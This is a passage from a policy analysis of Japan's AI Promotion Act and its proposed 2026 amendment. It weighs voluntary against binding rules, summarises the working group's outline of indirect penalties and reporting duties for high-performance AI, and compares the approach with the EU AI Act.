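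The cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. A draft of the second plan kept the same chapters and four areas of action, but the part on AI governance grew from about two pages to about four, more than any other area. Page counts are only a crude measure of emphasis. According to One Asia Lawyers, the adopted plan also commits the government to a "proactive and continual" review of its AI rules, including the Act itself. This is the most important change for companies, and it came just over ten months after the Act took full effect.

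## Are voluntary rules enough, or does Japan need binding ones?

We did not find JRI's own view of Japan's AI rules, and we found no sign that it took part in the government's 2026 review of the AI Promotion Act. None of the seven members of the Cabinet Office working group on the Act is from JRI, according to the list in 日本時事新聞. JRI was also not among the six AI companies that the group heard from on 11 November.

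The government has begun moving towards binding rules. In July 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi promised to review the Act so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI, according to *人工知能戦略本部* (Prime Minister's Office [首相官邸], 2026). On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill with penalties. The dispute is now mostly about how far binding rules should go.

### The case for voluntary rules, and its weak points

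Supporters of soft law usually argue first that it can be updated quickly. Hiroki Habuka, a former METI official now at Kyoto University, has argued in commentaries for CSIS that detailed legislation can't keep up with AI, so the government should set goals and let companies work out how to meet them. METI and MIC have revised the business guidelines about once a year, and any parliament is unlikely to amend a statute that often.

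But events in autumn 2026 weaken the argument. The working group on the Act first met on 28 October, and the outline of a bill was ready 30 days later. A separate group had been revising only the guidelines' section on risks since August. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), that group had drafted a classification and its basic approach after three meetings, and its secretariat had withheld its explanatory papers from the public each time. The bill still has to pass the Diet, so guidance will probably remain the quicker tool, but the difference in speed is much smaller when ministers consider a matter urgent. The Diet also debates bills in public.

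The second argument concerns innovation. At the November hearing, Google advised against a rigid approach to the most advanced AI and asked Japan not to impose duties that apply before a model's release. A member of the working group had warned earlier that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a rule covered them. But voluntary guidance can cause the same hesitation, as it did among companies unsure who was responsible for accidents.

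Anthropic's Japanese arm disagreed with Google. It called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy every country, 日本時事新聞 reports. Both companies have commercial interests here. Google would avoid delays to its products, while Anthropic could probably bear compliance costs that would burden a smaller rival. Their disagreement still shows that not all AI developers regard binding rules as a threat to innovation.

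The third argument is that companies care about their reputations. Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (工藤・実積・江間, 2026), in *透明性を起点とした AI の適正性確保に向けた提言*, compare legal duties and incentives as ways to make companies more open about their AI. They argue that incentives are attractive because countries disagree so much about AI governance that consistent legislation is unlikely in the short term. They give institutional investors an important role, and note that shareholder proposals on AI transparency have increased since 2023. They recommend encouraging the transparency reports that companies already publish voluntarily.

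The voluntary model's worst result so far is that some companies refused to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16 of the Act, without harm to their reputations. The working group reported the refusals in its outline of 18 November but named neither the companies nor the investigations, so customers and investors couldn't hold the refusals against anyone. This is evidence against the study group's expectation that a duty without penalties would still influence companies. The outline doesn't give the number of refusals, so they may have been rare, but even one could matter if it came from the developer of a dangerous model.

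Compliance with the business guidelines is also uneven, since fewer than half of the companies in the 2025 survey used them.

The last argument is that older binding laws back up soft law by covering the serious cases. Kyoko Yoshinaga argues that this combination works well in Japan's legal and cultural setting. Fujii, Tsunoda and colleagues found in 2024 that existing statutes already regulated AI to some degree, but added that many people also saw a need for new arrangements.

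At the working group's first meeting, members discussed a gap in the older laws. Laws for particular industries mostly regulate how a product is used, so nothing covers the stage at which a developer builds and tests a model. Members also discussed whether the government should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely, which Article 16 of the Act does not cover. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a report demanded only after harm had occurred would come too late to prevent it.

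Naka (中, 2026), a researcher at the Daiwa Institute of Research, warns in *企業の AI 導入・利用に必要な人権の視点* that companies' misuse of AI can threaten the rights of job applicants and consumers. Guidelines can recommend that a company explain its decisions, but neither they nor the Act can provide compensation for people treated unfairly, like the rejected applicants in the hiring example.

Foreign developers pose a problem for both voluntary and binding rules. Voluntary rules depend on the goodwill of companies whose management and engineers may be abroad. Binding rules could be worse if Japan can enforce them only within Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, told the working group that the burden would then fall on domestic companies, and asked for rules that work the same way wherever a provider or its servers are located.

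Criticism of the voluntary model predates the Act. In February 2024, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024), members of a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, argued in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* for regulating the most advanced models. They compared Japan with Europe, the United States and China, which they saw as moving towards regulating such models by law. After the Act took effect, Nakayama (中山, 2025) of Waseda University used it in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* as a case study of underlying problems in Japanese science and technology law.

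Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai now sit on the Cabinet Office's working group. Its other members include two from industry, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. But three of the seven members had taken an interest in binding rules well before the events of 2026, so the group's conclusions are not entirely a response to those events.

### What businesses and citizens wanted

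In a University of Tokyo study from November 2024, before the Act, Ogawa found that businesses and citizens shared many views, including support for stricter rules for greater risks. This undermines the idea that Japanese companies want freedom while the public wants control. However, the study's interviews show how companies reason, not how common that reasoning is, and a company that supports stricter rules in an interview may object once it sees the bill.

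The study also doesn't show whether rules should be voluntary or binding, since either kind can be based on risk. The survey that the government cited for its bill is more directly relevant, because most respondents thought AI needed regulation. But it doesn't show which AI to regulate, and the 2026 proposal covers far less than those respondents may have had in mind.

### The amendment proposed in November 2026

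At the working group's second meeting, officials divided AI into systems above a certain level of performance and all others, and divided risks into a few specific ones and the rest. Of the four resulting combinations, they saw a strong need for hard law in only one, high-performance AI that poses one of the specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover the other three.

The specific risks are that someone misuses AI for a cyberattack or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, or that AI behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. The outline of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, applies two tests to decide which providers the law would cover:

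- **Performance.** The AI must be capable of playing a central part in causing such harm. The group would consider exempting services that pose little risk by design, for example because they have one specialised use.
- **Use in Japan.** People in Japan must use the service to a certain extent. If they do, the law would apply to a foreign provider as well as a Japanese one.

The group hasn't set a number for either test. The EU and California measure performance by the amount of computing used to train a model, but one member pointed out that the computing needed for a given ability will fall. A threshold based on computing would then miss newer models that are just as dangerous. The alternative is to measure what a model can do, which requires someone to test it. That may be one reason the group also wants to expand the role of J-AISI, which already evaluates models.

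A provider that met both tests would have to take measures to keep its AI safe and report serious harm to the government. The government could also demand information, recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them. If a foreign developer's model helped criminals break into a Japanese hospital's computers, the developer would have to report the attack, and officials could demand to know how its safeguards had failed. If they found the safeguards inadequate, they could recommend better ones and then order them, whereas under the present Act they could only ask and advise.

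The group calls its penalties "indirect", meaning that a developer with poor safeguards would commit an offence only if it then defied the government. The outline is not entirely clear about which acts would be penalised. Its list of contents attaches penalties to breaches of reporting duties and orders, but its explanation also mentions failing to follow a recommendation. If that failure can be penalised, companies would in effect have to treat recommendations as orders.

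Indirect penalties suit a field in which nobody can yet define adequate safeguards precisely, because a company can tell whether it has answered a letter or obeyed an order. Their disadvantage is that the first serious incident could go unpunished, however careless the developer was. At the first meeting, members also raised emergency orders and direct punishment for cases that threaten public safety, but the outline's main provisions include neither.

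Google wanted companies to have to report only incidents that had caused serious damage in Japan, but the working group considers it essential for the government to collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or is likely. Under the outline, providers would apparently report only actual harm on their own initiative, so the government would have to learn of a near miss from someone else before it could ask the provider about it.

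Jiji Press has since reported, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo, as relayed by IT之家 (2026) in *日本拟修改人工智能法*, reported that the bill would require companies that develop and operate high-performance AI to take safety measures and report accidents, with penalties for those that don't comply.

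The available source for the size of the penalties is weaker. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a business that disobeys an order and up to a year in prison for individuals. Officials could also carry out on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures. These figures could change before the bill reaches the Diet.

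Enforcement abroad remains the hardest part. The law can cover foreign companies, but Japanese inspectors can't simply enter an office in California. A developer with a Japanese subsidiary and many Japanese customers has good reason to obey, but one that only publishes a model for anyone to download may have no staff or income in Japan. Members noted that the developer of such a model may be unknown.

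### How the EU's approach differs

The table compares the EU's AI Act with Japan's present law and the proposed amendment.

| | EU AI Act | Japan's Act today | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Banned uses, high-risk uses and lower-risk uses; separate rules for general-purpose models, including those that pose a "systemic risk" | None | One class: high-performance AI that could play a central part in serious harm |
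| Duties | Safety, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems; assessing and reducing risks for models with systemic risk | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures; report serious harm; answer the government's requests |
| Fines | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the gravest breaches; up to €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models | None | Reportedly up to 100 million yen, for disobeying an order |

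The EU presumes systemic risk in a general-purpose model if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This part of the EU's law is the closest to Japan's proposal, but the rest is much broader. The EU classifies tools that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk, so the hiring and loan-screening tools in the earlier examples would face binding requirements there. Japan's amendment would not cover them, because they are unlikely to help anyone attack a power grid or make a weapon.

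The fines differ even more. For a company with a worldwide turnover of 1 trillion yen, a 3% fine is 30 billion yen, or 300 times the reported Japanese maximum of 100 million yen. A large developer could treat the Japanese fine as a minor cost. The threat of prison, an inspection or public embarrassment would probably influence its managers more.

In November 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to postpone its high-risk AI rules by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026), an article in ARC Watching, attributes this to pressure from large technology companies and the US government, which objected that strict rules obstruct innovation. The deadline could not change until the European Parliament and the member states approved the plan. In March 2026, Shigehara still gave August 2026 as the date the EU's law would apply in full.

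This episode supports part of the Japanese case for soft law. The EU wrote detailed duties into a statute and then needed more legislation to move a date, whereas METI and MIC can change the guidelines themselves. The episode is weaker evidence against Japan's amendment, because the amendment would put far less detail into law and leave out the ordinary business uses that most of the EU's high-risk rules cover.

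### What would stay voluntary

The amendment would leave most of Japan's voluntary AI rules in place. The working group wrote that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, and that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI. The AI Guidelines for Business and J-AISI's testing guides would remain voluntary. Companies and individuals who only use AI would continue to follow existing laws and guidance.

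Binding rules would probably make little difference to JRI and its parent group. The group considers it reasonable for the original provider of a model to take the safety measures, and it urged caution about placing the same duties on a company that builds the model into its own service. JRI would usually be such a company when it develops an assistant or a screening tool for the SMBC Group. It would have new legal duties only if it offered its own high-performance model. It might benefit from the change, since the law would require developers to take safety measures that a single customer can't easily negotiate.

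Anthropic proposed that a voluntary report under the Hiroshima AI Process should count towards a developer's reporting duty in Japan. Developers would then have a stronger reason to write such reports, and the government would avoid asking for the same information twice. But a format designed for voluntary publication may leave out what an investigator most needs, such as details of a weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed.

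The proposal does not help the rejected job or loan applicant. The government is considering compensation and responsibility separately, and more slowly. A study group on civil liability for AI use had begun work by September 2025, when the Digital Agency (デジタル庁, 2025) listed it in *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向*. On 24 November 2026, another expert panel began considering who is responsible when an AI agent makes a contract, for example by placing an order that exceeds its user's budget. That panel plans to settle its basic approach by the end of the year, 日本時事新聞 reports.
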